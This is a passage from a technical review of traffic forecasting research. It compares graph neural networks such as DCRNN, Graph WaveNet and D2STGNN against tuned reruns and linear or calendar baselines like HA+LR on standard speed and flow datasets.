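D2STGNN has a lower MAE than DCRNN on every dataset, by about 6 percent on average, and its RMSE is 3 to 5 percent lower. Its MAE is also a little over 3 percent lower than Graph WaveNet's on average. STEP does slightly better than D2STGNN on PEMS-BAY and PEMS08, with MAEs of 1.48 and 14.00, but it uses a much longer traffic history.

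When rerun, DCRNN and Graph WaveNet have the same MAE on the two speed datasets, although the Graph WaveNet paper reported a lead over DCRNN on them. On the flow data, Graph WaveNet leads by 3 to 6 percent.

BasicTS+ includes seven graph models newer than Graph WaveNet, and four of them (AGCRN, MTGNN, StemGNN and GTS) have higher errors than Graph WaveNet on all six datasets. Shao and colleagues conclude that more intricate networks bring "very limited improvement" and suggest that researchers work on problems such as efficiency instead.

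Shao is also the first author of the papers on D2STGNN and STEP. Researchers know their own models best and may tune them better than other people's, so the comparison could be somewhat biased toward the newer models.

### Tuning Graph WaveNet in 2019

In a small 2019 study, *Incrementally Improving Graph WaveNet Performance on Traffic Prediction*, McCreery, Shleifer and Chitters reduced the model's average MAE on METR-LA from the published 3.04 to 2.98 without a new design. This 0.06 reduction was nearly as large as the 0.07 reduction, from 3.11 to 3.04, that Graph WaveNet, which came out the same year, had achieved over DCRNN.

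They made five changes to the model and its training, then removed each one in turn to see how much the error rose. Their own run of the original model had an MAE of 3.057, and the version with all five changes had 3.002.

| Change | Type | MAE without this change | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate cut by 3 percent after each pass through the data | training | 3.032 | 0.030 |
| 40 filters per layer instead of 32 | model size | 3.024 | 0.022 |
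| Stricter gradient clipping | training | 3.023 | 0.021 |
| Connection that bypasses the graph layer | architecture | 3.013 | 0.011 |
| Average speed in place of zeros in the input | data processing | 3.010 | 0.008 |

Only the bypass is a new architectural element. It adds a layer's input to the output of its graph convolution, which gives the early layers a stronger training signal. Without it the error is 3.013, so the other four changes account for 0.044 of the 0.055 reduction, or 80 percent. The number of filters is arguably part of the architecture too, since the larger layers increase the number of parameters by 54 percent. The five increases in the table add up to more than 0.055, so the effects of the changes overlap, and the smallest may be due to chance.

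Even with masking, the model receives the zeros as readings, and a speed of zero looks like a complete standstill. Replacing the zeros with the average speed makes the input less misleading.

McCreery and colleagues lowered the error from 3.002 to 2.98 in two further steps, neither of which involved a new kind of network. First, they trained the model on forecasts up to 30 minutes ahead and then on the full hour, which gave 2.99. Second, they used the 30-minute model for the first half hour and the full-hour model for the rest.

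The researchers chose the changes based on validation results and tested them on PEMS-BAY only at the end. The error there fell by 3 percent, so at least some of the benefit from tuning was not specific to the Los Angeles data.

For forecasts 60 minutes ahead on METR-LA, the version with five changes, from December 2019, has an MAE of 3.45. MTGNN, published a year later, has an MAE of 3.49, and DGCRN, from 2021, has 3.44. The tuned Graph WaveNet was about as accurate as these two newer designs, but later researchers rarely compared their models with it. The HimNet paper, from 2024, uses a Graph WaveNet with an MAE of 3.51 for comparison.

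The tuning study also suggests that Graph WaveNet could have done better in BasicTS+. Its error there was 3.03 on METR-LA, slightly below the original paper's 3.04, but McCreery and colleagues got 3.00 from a single network. Measured against 3.00, D2STGNN's gain would be 4 percent instead of 5. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different protocols.

### Other benchmarks

Others had attempted a fair comparison before BasicTS+. In 2021, Li, Feng and colleagues complained of "a severe lack of fair comparison" and published DGCRN together with a benchmark of 15 older methods. LibCity, an open software library for traffic prediction, appeared the same year. Shao and colleagues name both among earlier benchmarks and object that many of these train each model in its own pipeline, which brings back some of the differences a benchmark should remove.

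Two other benchmarks chose their training settings differently. *DL-Traff* (Jiang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) used one default optimiser, learning rate and batch size for all models, with plain MAE as the loss and only past speeds as input. *STG4Traffic* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) followed the settings in each model's original paper, with some further tuning. The table compares the two benchmarks' 60-minute MAEs with those in the original papers.

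| Dataset | Model | Original paper | Luo and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | DCRNN | 3.60 | 3.59 | 5.08 |
| METR-LA | Graph WaveNet | 3.53 | 3.52 | 4.85 |
| METR-LA | MTGNN | 3.49 | 3.46 | 4.87 |
| PEMS-BAY | DCRNN | 2.07 | 2.01 | 2.09 |
| PEMS-BAY | Graph WaveNet | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.99 |
| PEMS-BAY | MTGNN | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.95 |
| PEMS-BAY | GMAN | 1.86 | 1.88 | 2.19 |

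In the DL-Traff column, the errors on METR-LA are about 40 percent too high, while those on PEMS-BAY are almost right, except for GMAN's. AGCRN's scores in the SIMBAD paper follow the same pattern, and the likely cause is again the handling of missing readings. Jiang and colleagues write that they ignored zeros when calculating the errors, but they don't mention masking them in the training loss. The models therefore probably learned to forecast zeros, though a fault in the error calculation could have a similar effect. The lack of a time-of-day input is a less likely cause. When McCreery and colleagues removed the time of day from the original Graph WaveNet, its average MAE rose only from 3.06 to 3.1.

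A mistake that affects all models may still leave their relative accuracy unchanged. In DL-Traff, Graph WaveNet's error is 5 percent lower than DCRNN's on both datasets, which is similar to other estimates of the gap, even though the METR-LA scores can't be compared with those in other papers.

Luo and colleagues reproduced the original scores much more closely. They are also a direct source for the claim of a 15 to 20 percent improvement over five years, which they say their speed and flow tables both show.

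The tables do contain differences that large, but only between the weakest and strongest models. On METR-LA at 60 minutes, the error falls by 19 percent from T-GCN (4.29) to DGCRN (3.48). T-GCN came out in 2019, a year after DCRNN, and was much less accurate, so it is an odd baseline for measuring progress. From DCRNN to DGCRN, the error falls by 3.1 percent on METR-LA and 4.5 percent on PEMS-BAY. The gains at 15 and 30 minutes are between 4 and 5 percent.

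The flow results follow the same pattern. The strongest model, DAAGCN, has 20 percent lower error than the weakest, MSTGCN, on PEMS04 and 17 percent lower error on PEMS08. MTGNN, from 2020, has errors only 2 to 3 percent above DAAGCN's. The flow table does not include DCRNN or Graph WaveNet.

### Seventeen models on PEMS04

In *A comprehensive review of traffic flow prediction*, published online on 31 December 2025, Zhang, Lin and colleagues reran 17 neural models on PEMS04, including several too new for the BasicTS+ table. They ran all 17 on the same hardware, with the settings from each model's original paper.

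| Model | Rerun by Zhang and colleagues | Rerun by Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DCRNN | 21.00 | 19.66 |
| STGCN | 21.03 | 19.76 |
| Graph WaveNet | 18.80 | 18.80 |
| D2STGNN | 18.38 | 18.32 |
| STEP | 18.31 | 18.32 |
| PDFormer | 18.46 | not tested |
| STAEformer | 20.76 | not tested |
| STD-MAE | 17.89 | not tested |
| ST-SSL | 16.89 | not tested |

The two studies agree closely on Graph WaveNet, D2STGNN and STEP. Both report an error of 18.80 for Graph WaveNet, which is good evidence that the published scores of 24 to 28 came from poor training. Half of the 14 newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested have a higher error than Graph WaveNet. STD-MAE, published five years after Graph WaveNet, improves on it by 4.8 percent.

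DCRNN and STGCN do noticeably worse than in BasicTS+, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues used the models' original settings without further tuning. DCRNN's settings come from experiments on traffic speeds, not vehicle counts. STD-MAE's gain over DCRNN is 15 percent with a DCRNN score of 21.00, but 9 percent with 19.66. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the old models, not just running them on the same machine as the new ones.

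ST-SSL's score of 16.89 is an outlier. It is 5.6 percent below STD-MAE's and 10 percent below Graph WaveNet's, which would make ST-SSL by far the biggest advance in the table. Zhang and colleagues don't comment on the score in their analysis.

A difference in the task may explain the score. ST-SSL comes from research on city maps divided into grid squares, where models often forecast only the next time step, as they do in DL-Traff's grid experiments. An error for the next five minutes would be lower than an average over a whole hour. It is unclear whether the rerun measured only the next step, but the score is weak evidence of progress until someone reproduces it.

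Another experiment in the same review suggests caution about small differences in error. Zhang and colleagues trained Graph WaveNet on parts of the training data and got an MAE of 19.66 with 10 percent of it, 20.12 with 30 percent and 19.87 with 50 percent. More data should not make a model worse, so quirks of the samples or of single training runs must change the MAE by several tenths of a vehicle.

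### Do reruns undertrain the new models?

Reruns can also underrate newer models, just as earlier papers underrated old ones. STAEformer is a likely example. Its MAE is 20.76 in the 17-model study but 18.22 on HyperAI's online leaderboard, *Traffic Prediction On Pems04*. Its MAPE in the rerun is also 20 percent, far above the 10 to 15 percent of the other neural models, so something probably went wrong in the rerun. The rerun's MAE puts this 2023 model 10 percent behind Graph WaveNet, while the leaderboard's would put it 3 percent ahead. GMAN is a similar case, with an error on PEMS-BAY of 2.19 in DL-Traff and 1.88 in STG4Traffic.

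For some new models, Zhang and colleagues got results close to those listed on HyperAI. They got 17.89 for STD-MAE, which HyperAI lists at 17.80, and 18.39 for DDGCRN, which it lists at 18.45.

The objection has less force against BasicTS+. Its two most accurate graph models come from Shao's own group, but their scores on PEMS04 agree with those of Zhang and colleagues. For AGCRN and MTGNN, which other groups developed, BasicTS+ reports lower errors than STG4Traffic on PEMS04 and PEMS08. The tuning rule may even favour newer models. AGCRN was published with scores on these two datasets, which gave the rerun a target to reach, but there were no such scores for DCRNN and Graph WaveNet. The StemGNN and GTS results on the flow data have not been cross-checked against another study, and better tuning might improve them.

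A more serious limitation is that the BasicTS+ table includes no models from after 2022. Graph WaveNet has the same score in both studies, so we can cautiously compare their results on PEMS04. The error falls from 19.66 for DCRNN to 17.89 for STD-MAE, or 9 percent in six years. Part of this gain may come from the three days of traffic history that STD-MAE uses in pre-training.

Reruns also give the old models the benefit of newer training methods, which some would call unfair to the researchers who developed those methods. DCRNN's published average MAE on METR-LA, as quoted by McCreery and colleagues, was 3.11, and it is 3.03 in BasicTS+. D2STGNN's is 2.88, which is 7.4 percent lower than DCRNN's published result. About a third of that improvement comes from rerunning DCRNN under the newer protocol. That third is as useful to a road authority as the rest, and it doesn't require a new model.

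## Linear and calendar baselines

Reruns compare neural networks with one another, so they don't show how much the networks improve on simpler methods. Rodrigues (2022), in *On the importance of stationarity, strong baselines and benchmarks in transport prediction*, used the weekly pattern in traffic by combining a weekly average with a linear regression. This method often performed nearly as well as the graph models and sometimes better.

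### How HA+LR makes a forecast

The method, HA+LR, starts from the weekly historical average a_t, a sensor's mean training reading for each time of day and day of the week. With five-minute data there are 2,016 such averages per sensor. Subtracting the average from a reading leaves the departure from normal traffic:

$$y'_t = y_t - a_t$$

A linear regression then predicts the next departure from the last h departures. Adding the weekly average back gives the forecast:

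$$\hat y_t = a_t + \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{h}\beta_j\,y'_{t-j}$$

Suppose a sensor's average speeds on Mondays are 50 miles per hour at 7:50, 48 at 7:55 and 45 at 8:00. This Monday it recorded 44 at 7:50 and 40 at 7:55, so the departures are −6 and −8. To keep the sum short, take h = 2, an intercept of zero, and coefficients of 0.7 for the latest departure and 0.2 for the one before. The predicted departure at 8:00 is 0.7 × (−8) + 0.2 × (−6) = −6.8, and the forecast is 45 − 6.8 = 38.2 miles per hour.

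To forecast an hour ahead, one can fit a separate regression or apply the one-step regression twelve times. Either way, the latest departures from the average usually get less weight than in a one-step forecast. If the coefficients for 8:55 were 0.3 and 0.1 and the average speed at that time were 52, the forecast would be 52 − 3.0 = 49.0. As the horizon grows, the HA+LR forecast approaches normal traffic for that hour of the week. An autoregression on the raw readings instead drifts towards the sensor's overall mean, which is a poor forecast in the rush hour.

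HA+LR takes seconds to compute and needs no tuning. It uses no readings from other sensors, so any advantage a graph model has over it could come from the graph or from the network's ability to learn non-linear patterns.

### Results on nine datasets

Rodrigues took nine datasets from eight publications with public code and reran the publications' proposed models with the original splits, horizons and error measures. The table compares HA+LR with each proposed model at the longest horizon. The errors are MAEs, except for Seattle, where they are RMSEs. A minus sign means HA+LR has the lower error.

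| Dataset | Quantity | Horizon | Weekly average | HA+LR | Proposed model | HA+LR against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeMSD7(M) | speed, California | 45 min | 3.90 | 3.45 | STGCN, 3.57 | −3.4% |
| METR-LA | speed, Los Angeles | 60 min | 4.19 | 4.02 | DCRNN, 3.60 | +11.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | speed, Bay Area | 60 min | 2.58 | 2.22 | DCRNN, 2.07 | +7.2% |
| PEMS04 | flow, Bay Area | average of 12 steps | 26.26 | 20.03 | STG-NCDE, 19.21 | +4.3% |
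| Urban1 | speed, South Korea | 60 min | 3.18 | 3.13 | DDP-GCN, 2.99 | +4.7% |
| SZ-taxi | speed, Shenzhen | 60 min | 4.63 | 3.55 | T-GCN, 4.67 | −23.9% |
| Seattle | speed | 5 min | 9.82 | 3.95 | LSTM-ReMF, 4.42 | −10.6% |
| Citi Bike, trips | bikes, New York | average of 12 steps | 1.73 | 1.74 | CCRNN, 1.74 | −0.1% |
| Citi Bike, flows | bikes, New York | 3 hours | 5.97 | 5.56 | 3DGCN, 6.99 | −20.5% |

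HA+LR has the lower error on five of the nine datasets, although one is nearly a tie. The long horizons suit a calendar method. STGCN's error is 9 percent below HA+LR's at fifteen minutes ahead on PeMSD7(M), and 3DGCN's is 6 percent below at one hour ahead on the bike flows.

Some of the baselines' wins were also against weak neural models. On SZ-taxi, T-GCN was less accurate at 60 minutes than the weekly average alone, and its code did not reproduce the scores in the original paper. Work on the Seattle model focused mainly on coping with missing data, but the comparison used its results without missing data. On METR-LA, PEMS-BAY and PEMS04, which matter most for claims of progress, the neural models had lower MAE than the baselines.

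### What happens to DCRNN's lead

The choice of baseline changes DCRNN's advantage on METR-LA by far more than any later improvement in graph models. In the table, VAR (vector autoregression) predicts each sensor's readings from the past readings of all sensors, and FC-LSTM is a recurrent network without a graph.

| Method | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | DCRNN's lead at 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
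| ARIMA | 3.99 | 5.15 | 6.90 | 48% |
| VAR | 4.42 | 5.41 | 6.52 | 45% |
| FC-LSTM | 3.44 | 3.77 | 4.37 | 18% |
| Weekly average | 4.19 | 4.19 | 4.19 | 14% |
| HA+LR | 3.28 | 3.68 | 4.02 | 10% |
| DCRNN | 2.77 | 3.15 | 3.60 | – |

An hour ahead, DCRNN's error is 48 percent lower than that of ARIMA, the standard statistical model for time series, but only a tenth lower than that of HA+LR. The comparison with ARIMA was always generous to DCRNN because, as Martin and colleagues note, the original DCRNN paper also included a historical average among its baselines. At 60 minutes, this weekly average beats ARIMA by a wide margin without using any of the day's readings.

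At 15 minutes, DCRNN's lead over HA+LR is 16 percent, larger than at 60 minutes. Rodrigues attributes this to the links between sensors, which help more at short horizons. A queue two miles down the road may reach a sensor within 15 minutes, but after an hour it may have cleared.

Later networks have reduced the error further. STAEformer's published 60-minute error is 3.34 miles per hour, which is 0.68 (17 percent) below HA+LR's. But DCRNN had already achieved 0.42 of that reduction in 2018, and the next five years of research added 0.26.

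### Why HA+LR does better on RMSE

At 60 minutes on METR-LA, HA+LR has a lower RMSE than DCRNN (7.32 versus 7.59) but a higher MAE. On PEMS-BAY, HA+LR has a lower RMSE than DCRNN at all three horizons, and the difference at 60 minutes is 6 percent.

This reversal probably has more to do with the training loss than with a better ability to predict traffic jams. Most of these networks are trained to minimise the MAE, which pushes their forecasts towards the median outcome, whereas linear regression minimises squared errors, which pushes its forecasts towards the mean. Suppose that under given conditions, traffic flows at 60 miles per hour nine times out of ten and at 20 otherwise. Forecasting the median of 60 gives an MAE of 4.0 and an RMSE of 12.6. Forecasting the mean of 56 raises the MAE to 7.2 but lowers the RMSE to 12.0.

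Both forecasts use the same information, but each scores better on a different measure. Comparing models on MAE alone therefore slightly disadvantages a linear model fitted to squared errors, while comparing them on RMSE alone disadvantages the networks.

### Validation data and missing readings

Rodrigues added the validation data to the training data when computing the weekly averages. The networks don't train on those extra weeks, which matter most for short datasets. PEMS04's training data cover five weeks, so each average would come from about five readings, and the validation data raise that to between six and seven. If the readings for a time slot vary independently from week to week around a fixed mean, with standard deviation σ, a forecast from the average of n readings has an error of

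$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

Using the validation data then lowers the error of the weekly average by about 2 percent on PEMS04 and half a percent on METR-LA. The benefit could be larger in practice, because the validation weeks come right before the test period and reflect any recent changes in traffic. For HA+LR on PEMS04, 2 percent is 0.4 vehicles, about the same as the gap between its MAE of 20.03 and DCRNN's 19.66 in the BasicTS+ rerun, so using the validation data could change the ranking of methods this close.

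Holidays are another small advantage. HA+LR treats them as Sundays, and Presidents' Day falls within the twelve or so test days of PEMS04.

The paper does not state how HA+LR handles missing readings, only that its error measures follow the original publications. The weekly average's MAE on METR-LA is only 4.19. Missing readings, which are recorded as zeros, would add more than that on their own if they were counted, so the test errors almost certainly exclude them. The averages probably exclude them too, because including the zeros would lower the averages by about 8 percent and make them wrong most of the time.

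False zeros among the last twelve readings would lower the regression's forecast, so better handling of gaps in the input might reduce HA+LR's error on METR-LA.

### Misdefined and copied baselines

An ARIMA model has three settings: the number of past readings it uses, the number of times it replaces readings with their differences, and the number of past forecast errors it uses. When reproducing other papers' results, Rodrigues found that some "ARIMA" baselines were ARIMA(1,0,0) models, which use only the latest reading. Such a model's forecast for k steps ahead is

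$$\hat y_{t+k} = \mu + \varphi^k\,(y_t-\mu)$$

where μ is the sensor's overall mean and φ a coefficient below one. With a mean of 58 miles per hour, φ = 0.95 and a current speed of 30, the forecast an hour ahead is 58 − 0.54 × 28 = 42.9. It is the same at 8 a.m., when the jam is about to get worse, and at 10 a.m., when it is about to clear.

The term "historical average" is also ambiguous. *Deep Learning for Road Traffic Forecasting* (Manibardo, Laña and Del Ser, 2020), a review of about 150 papers, found it used both for the mean at the same time and weekday and for a rolling average of the last few readings. The rolling average can be less accurate than simply repeating the latest reading. If a speed falls by 3 miles per hour every five minutes, from 60 to 27, the average of the twelve readings is 43.5, which is 16.5 miles per hour above the latest one.

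The recent comparison of 17 neural models on PEMS04 lists a historical average with an MAE of 38.03, which is 45 percent above the 26.26 that Rodrigues obtained with weekly averages, probably because it is a rolling average. The table's scores for ARIMA (MAE 33.73) and VAR (24.54) are identical to those in Rodrigues's table, including the RMSE and MAPE, and Rodrigues had marked them as taken from the STG-NCDE paper. These copied scores represented classical methods alongside newly trained networks, even though HA+LR had reached an MAE of 20.03 three years earlier. Six of the 17 networks, including DCRNN, STGCN and STG-NCDE, have a higher error than HA+LR.

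Scores copied from earlier publications have also made HA+LR look better than it is. On PEMS04, HA+LR beats 16 of the 19 other methods in Rodrigues's table, but 18 of those 19 scores are copied. One is an error of 24.89 for Graph WaveNet, which reached 18.80 when researchers trained it properly. The copied errors for DCRNN and STGCN are above 21, but in the BasicTS+ rerun both models have errors slightly below HA+LR's.

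Weak baselines can lead to sweeping conclusions. *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2025) compares its model with a historical average and ARIMA, among others, and concludes that statistical methods have "a fatal representation learning bottleneck". *A Global-Local Graph Attention Network for Traffic Forecasting* (2026) still uses ARIMA and support vector regression, an older machine learning method, as its traditional baselines on the speed data. The only simple rule among the baselines in *CoReFlow* (2026) forecasts the next hour by repeating the last hour's readings, so its forecast for 8:05 is the reading from 7:05. *CoReFlow* also compares against STID, a strong neural model without a graph, which makes its comparison more demanding than the simple rule alone would suggest.

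### The 2026 audit

Martin and colleagues examined the datasets before comparing any models. For every sensor, they measured how strongly a reading correlates with three hours of the sensor's own past readings and with the past readings of its neighbours on the road graph. They also calculated a partial correlation, which measures what the neighbours add once the sensor's own reading from the same earlier time is known. If traffic always slows down at two neighbouring sensors together, the ordinary correlation between them is high, but the partial correlation can be close to zero.

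On all six traffic datasets, a sensor's own past was a stronger signal than its neighbours. The partial correlation with the neighbours was fairly small but lasted over many time steps. These measures capture only linear relationships with directly linked sensors. They also don't remove the daily pattern, and they control for only one of a sensor's own past readings at a time. Some of the remaining correlation between neighbours could therefore come from the daily pattern or from the sensor's other readings in the last hour.

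The audit's linear baseline is an autoregression on the last twelve readings, AR(12). Martin and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each sensor and each of the twelve horizons. They penalized large coefficients and used the validation data to choose the penalty. A second version adds the time of day as a Fourier series, a sum of sine and cosine waves that can approximate the average daily pattern. Using a separate coefficient for each quarter-hour of the day instead worked about as well.

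The table shows MAEs averaged over twelve steps. The scores for Graph WaveNet and D2STGNN come from the BasicTS+ rerun. The last column shows a combined model in which Graph WaveNet corrects the linear forecast.

| Dataset | AR(12) | AR(12) + Fourier | Graph WaveNet | D2STGNN | Graph WaveNet + AR(12) + Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 4.10 | 3.75 | 3.03 | 2.88 | 3.06 |
| PEMS-BAY | 2.25 | 2.07 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.60 |
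| PEMS03 | 21.60 | 17.08 | 14.59 | 14.63 | 14.38 |
| PEMS04 | 27.79 | 22.01 | 18.80 | 18.32 | 18.46 |
| PEMS07 | 31.54 | 24.52 | 20.44 | 19.49 | 20.21 |
| PEMS08 | 22.42 | 17.90 | 14.67 | 14.10 | 13.95 |

Adding the time of day lowers the linear model's error by 20 to 22 percent on the flow data, but only by 8 to 9 percent on the speed data. The number of vehicles rises and falls with the time of day, whereas speeds stay near the limit unless a road is congested.

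Even with the time of day as an input, the linear model is less accurate than the networks. Martin and colleagues put the gap at 15 to 35 percent. The linear model's error is 17 percent higher than that of the best BasicTS+ network on PEMS03 and 36 percent higher on PEMS-BAY. The audit's finding that linear methods can beat graph networks applies only to non-traffic data, such as weekly chickenpox cases, where ARIMA with a yearly pattern had a lower error than the graph models, most of which did not receive that pattern.

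### Why the two studies give different impressions

Rodrigues's results suggest that simple methods nearly match graph models, but the audit's traffic results suggest otherwise. The biggest reason for the difference is that HA+LR uses the day of the week and the audit's linear models don't. Suppose 500 vehicles pass a sensor at 8 a.m. on weekdays and 200 on weekends. The time-of-day average across all seven days is 414, which is 86 too low on weekdays and 214 too high on weekends. Recent readings correct part of this error, but they correct less of it as the forecast horizon grows.

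On PEMS04, linear and calendar methods from several studies rank in order of how much calendar information they use. DLinear, which Lee and colleagues used as a baseline for SIMBAD, is a linear network without calendar inputs. The last column shows how far each method's error is above D2STGNN's 18.32.

| Method | Recent readings | Calendar information | MAE on PEMS04 | Above D2STGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
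| "ARIMA", copied score | yes | none | 33.73 | 84% |
| DLinear | yes | none | 28.34 | 55% |
| AR(12) | yes | none | 27.79 | 52% |
| Weekly average | no | time of day and weekday | 26.26 | 43% |
| AR(12) + Fourier | yes | time of day | 22.01 | 20% |
| HA+LR | yes | time of day and weekday | 20.03 | 9% |

The errors of DLinear and AR(12) are within about 4 percent of each other on all four flow datasets. Since different groups ran them, this is good evidence that a linear model without calendar information can't get an error much below 28 on PEMS04. A paper that uses DLinear as its only linear baseline will therefore find a large gap between that baseline and deep learning models. A weekly average would close most of this gap.

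The drop in error from 22.01 to 20.03 closes more than half of the linear model's remaining gap to D2STGNN. Adding the day of the week is probably the main cause, although the validation data and the holiday rule may have contributed. D2STGNN also receives the day of the week, so HA+LR is the fairer comparison for it. The day of the week matters less on METR-LA, where HA+LR's errors at 15, 30 and 60 minutes average 3.66, compared with 3.75 for AR(12) with the time of day. HA+LR's average over all twelve steps would be slightly lower than 3.66.

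The error measure also matters. Martin and colleagues report only MAE for traffic, although their linear models, like HA+LR, minimise squared errors. Rodrigues also reports RMSE, and several of HA+LR's best results are on that measure.

The two studies also chose different models to compare with HA+LR. On the two standard speed datasets, Rodrigues used DCRNN, from 2018, and older methods. The audit used scores from BasicTS+, which trained its networks better and included newer ones such as D2STGNN, from 2022. Even so, DCRNN's rerun error on PEMS04 is less than 2 percent below HA+LR's, while D2STGNN's is 8.5 percent below.

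### A pre-trained model as a baseline

Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues (2026), in *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting*, repeated the comparison with Chronos-2, the general forecaster, without training it on any of the datasets. They gave it the past week of readings instead of the last hour, so its input included traffic at the same time a week earlier. On PEMS04 its average MAE was 18.83, 6 percent below HA+LR's and almost the same as that of a well-trained Graph WaveNet. On PEMS-BAY its error at 60 minutes was 1.95, compared with 2.07 for DCRNN and 2.22 for HA+LR.

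Chronos-2 needs no road map and no training on local traffic, so it is a demanding baseline for any specialised model. It can also pass information between sensors, so its results don't isolate what can be predicted from a sensor's own history.

On METR-LA, however, Chronos-2 had a 60-minute error of 4.72, well above HA+LR's 4.02. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues suggest that the dataset has complex spatial interactions that Chronos-2 misses. The many gaps in METR-LA are another possible cause. The paper mentions masking only for the MAPE, and a week of input with long runs of zeros could distort the forecasts of a model that wasn't trained on the dataset.

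### Networks that correct a linear forecast

If a linear model already captures much of the signal, a network can concentrate on what is left. Martin and colleagues tested this by adding a network's correction ê to the forecast of the autoregression:

$$\hat y_{t+k} = \hat y^{\,\mathrm{AR}}_{t+k} + \hat e_{t+k}$$

The network receives the linear model's forecast for the next step and its errors over the last hour. With these inputs, Graph WaveNet's error was 1 to 2 percent lower than in BasicTS+ on PEMS03, PEMS04 and PEMS07, and 5 percent lower on PEMS08. On the two speed datasets, it was about 1 percent higher.

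Martin and colleagues write that the combined models consistently beat the others on the flow data, even those that use the day of the week as an input. Their table supports this only for PEMS03 and PEMS08. On PEMS04 and PEMS07, D2STGNN and STID have lower errors. The table also compares new runs of the combined models with scores from BasicTS+, so part of a 1 or 2 percent difference could come from the training set-up. The gain on PEMS08 is harder to dismiss. It brings a 2019 model's error slightly below D2STGNN's without a new kind of graph layer.

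A linear signal should be easy for a large network to learn, so it is odd that handing it over helps at all. The audit offers a possible explanation from artificial data for 50 sensors, in which each reading depends on the sensor's own previous value and on its neighbours' values from p steps earlier:

$$X_{i,t} = a_i X_{i,t-1} + \lambda\sum_{j\ne i} w_{ij}X_{j,t-p} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Because Martin and colleagues knew the true equation, they could calculate how much a forecast that used the graph perfectly would improve on one that used only a sensor's own past. They measured what share of that improvement each model achieved over ARIMA. T-GCN, the graph model that HA+LR beat on SZ-taxi, achieved 88 percent when the sensors were alike, but as little as about 32 percent when their memory coefficients a_i varied. With two extra parameters per sensor, its share stayed between 80 and 94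 percent. One set of shared weights apparently fits sensors that behave differently poorly, while a separate regression for each sensor avoids this problem.

Delayed influence from neighbours was an even bigger problem. T-GCN blends a sensor's own reading with its neighbours' readings before processing them, so it can't weight the two differently over time. With delays of one to ten steps, its average score was −133 percent, far worse than ARIMA. A version with separate weights for the sensor's own reading averaged 84 percent, and DCRNN, which already has such weights, averaged 82. The better traffic models therefore don't share this second weakness. Simulated data can't show how much the first weakness reduces their accuracy on real roads.

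Using a network to correct a statistical forecast doesn't always help. In *Do Operators Need Deep Learning to Forecast Shared-Bike Demand Around Metro Stations?*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) forecast hourly bike trips at 342 metro stations in Shanghai. Their statistical method scales a typical daily profile by recent activity, and at single stations it was as accurate as the best of three deep learning models. When they gave a network the statistical forecast to correct, there was almost nothing left for it to learn. The small counts may explain the difference from traffic. With an average of 1.9 trips an hour, random arrivals alone would vary by about 1.4 trips, or 73 percent of the mean. For 200 vehicles in five minutes, the same randomness is only 7 percent of the mean, which leaves more room for a better model.

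### Deep and shallow models on single roads

In a 2020 review, Manibardo and colleagues questioned whether traffic forecasting needs deep learning. They criticised papers that compared a new network only with other networks or with poorly tuned statistical models. They recommended including at least one naive method in every comparison, because a complex model that barely beats it isn't worth the extra effort.

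They also ran a benchmark on a year of data from each of four sources: traffic flow in Madrid and on Californian freeways, and speeds in New York and Seattle. At ten locations per source, 16 methods predicted the next four readings from the last five at the same location. The simplest method repeated the latest value. The others were five shallow methods, including linear regression; five ensembles, which combine many decision trees or other simple models; and five deep networks. Each method with adjustable settings received 30 tuning trials.

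The deep networks and most of the ensembles were about equally accurate, and the shallow methods were slightly behind. At the shortest horizons, repeating the latest value was hard to beat. A statistical comparison of the deep networks and the ensembles found no clear winner. Two of the networks were slightly more likely to beat the gradient-boosting ensembles, while ensembles of randomised trees matched or outperformed the networks.

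The benchmark may have been too coarse to detect gains as small as those traffic papers report. It measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the readings that a forecast explains, and treated scores less than 0.001 apart as equal. Models with R² scores of 0.950 and 0.951 differ in RMSE by 1 percent, but models with scores of 0.990 and 0.991 differ by 5 percent, which is as large as many published improvements. Manibardo and colleagues report that R² was high throughout on the Californian data, which come from the same source as most of the standard datasets.

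The task was also deliberately simple. None of the models were given the time of day or readings from other roads, so the networks had few complex relationships to learn. The result is good evidence that depth alone adds little when a model uses only the last few readings from one road, but it doesn't show how much a network can gain from other sensors' readings.

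## Models with the graph removed

A graph model's lead over HA+LR could come from its graph or from its non-linear layers. Comparing neural networks with and without a graph separates the two.

Removing the graph without replacing it makes forecasts worse. *Graph Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2023) compares one recurrent network with and without message passing, the exchange of information between linked sensors. The best version with message passing lowers the MAE from 3.54 to 3.24 (8 percent) on METR-LA and from 1.77 to 1.66 (6 percent) on PEMS-BAY. Martin and colleagues trained an LSTM, a standard recurrent network without a graph, on all six datasets. Its errors are 9 to 15 percent higher than those of Graph WaveNet in BasicTS+.

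A graph may not be the only way to close that gap. Between 2021 and 2023, four papers presented networks that have no graph layers but match many graph models.

### STID: a label for every sensor

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal Identity*, built STID from plain feed-forward layers, which compute weighted sums of their inputs. One such layer (FC) turns a sensor's last twelve readings into a list of 32 numbers. STID then attaches three labels of 32 numbers each, one for the sensor, one for the time of day and one for the day of the week:

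$$z_{i,t} = \mathrm{FC}\left(x_{i,t-11},\dots,x_{i,t}\right)\,\Vert\,E_i\,\Vert\,T^{\mathrm{day}}_t\,\Vert\,T^{\mathrm{week}}_t$$

The sign ∥ means joining lists end to end. The labels are trainable, like the embeddings in Graph WaveNet. Three blocks then process the resulting 128 numbers. Each block computes a correction and adds it to its input:

$$z^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{FC}_2\left(\sigma\left(\mathrm{FC}_1(z^{(l)})\right)\right) + z^{(l)}$$

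where σ is a simple non-linear function. A last layer turns the result into all twelve forecasts at once.

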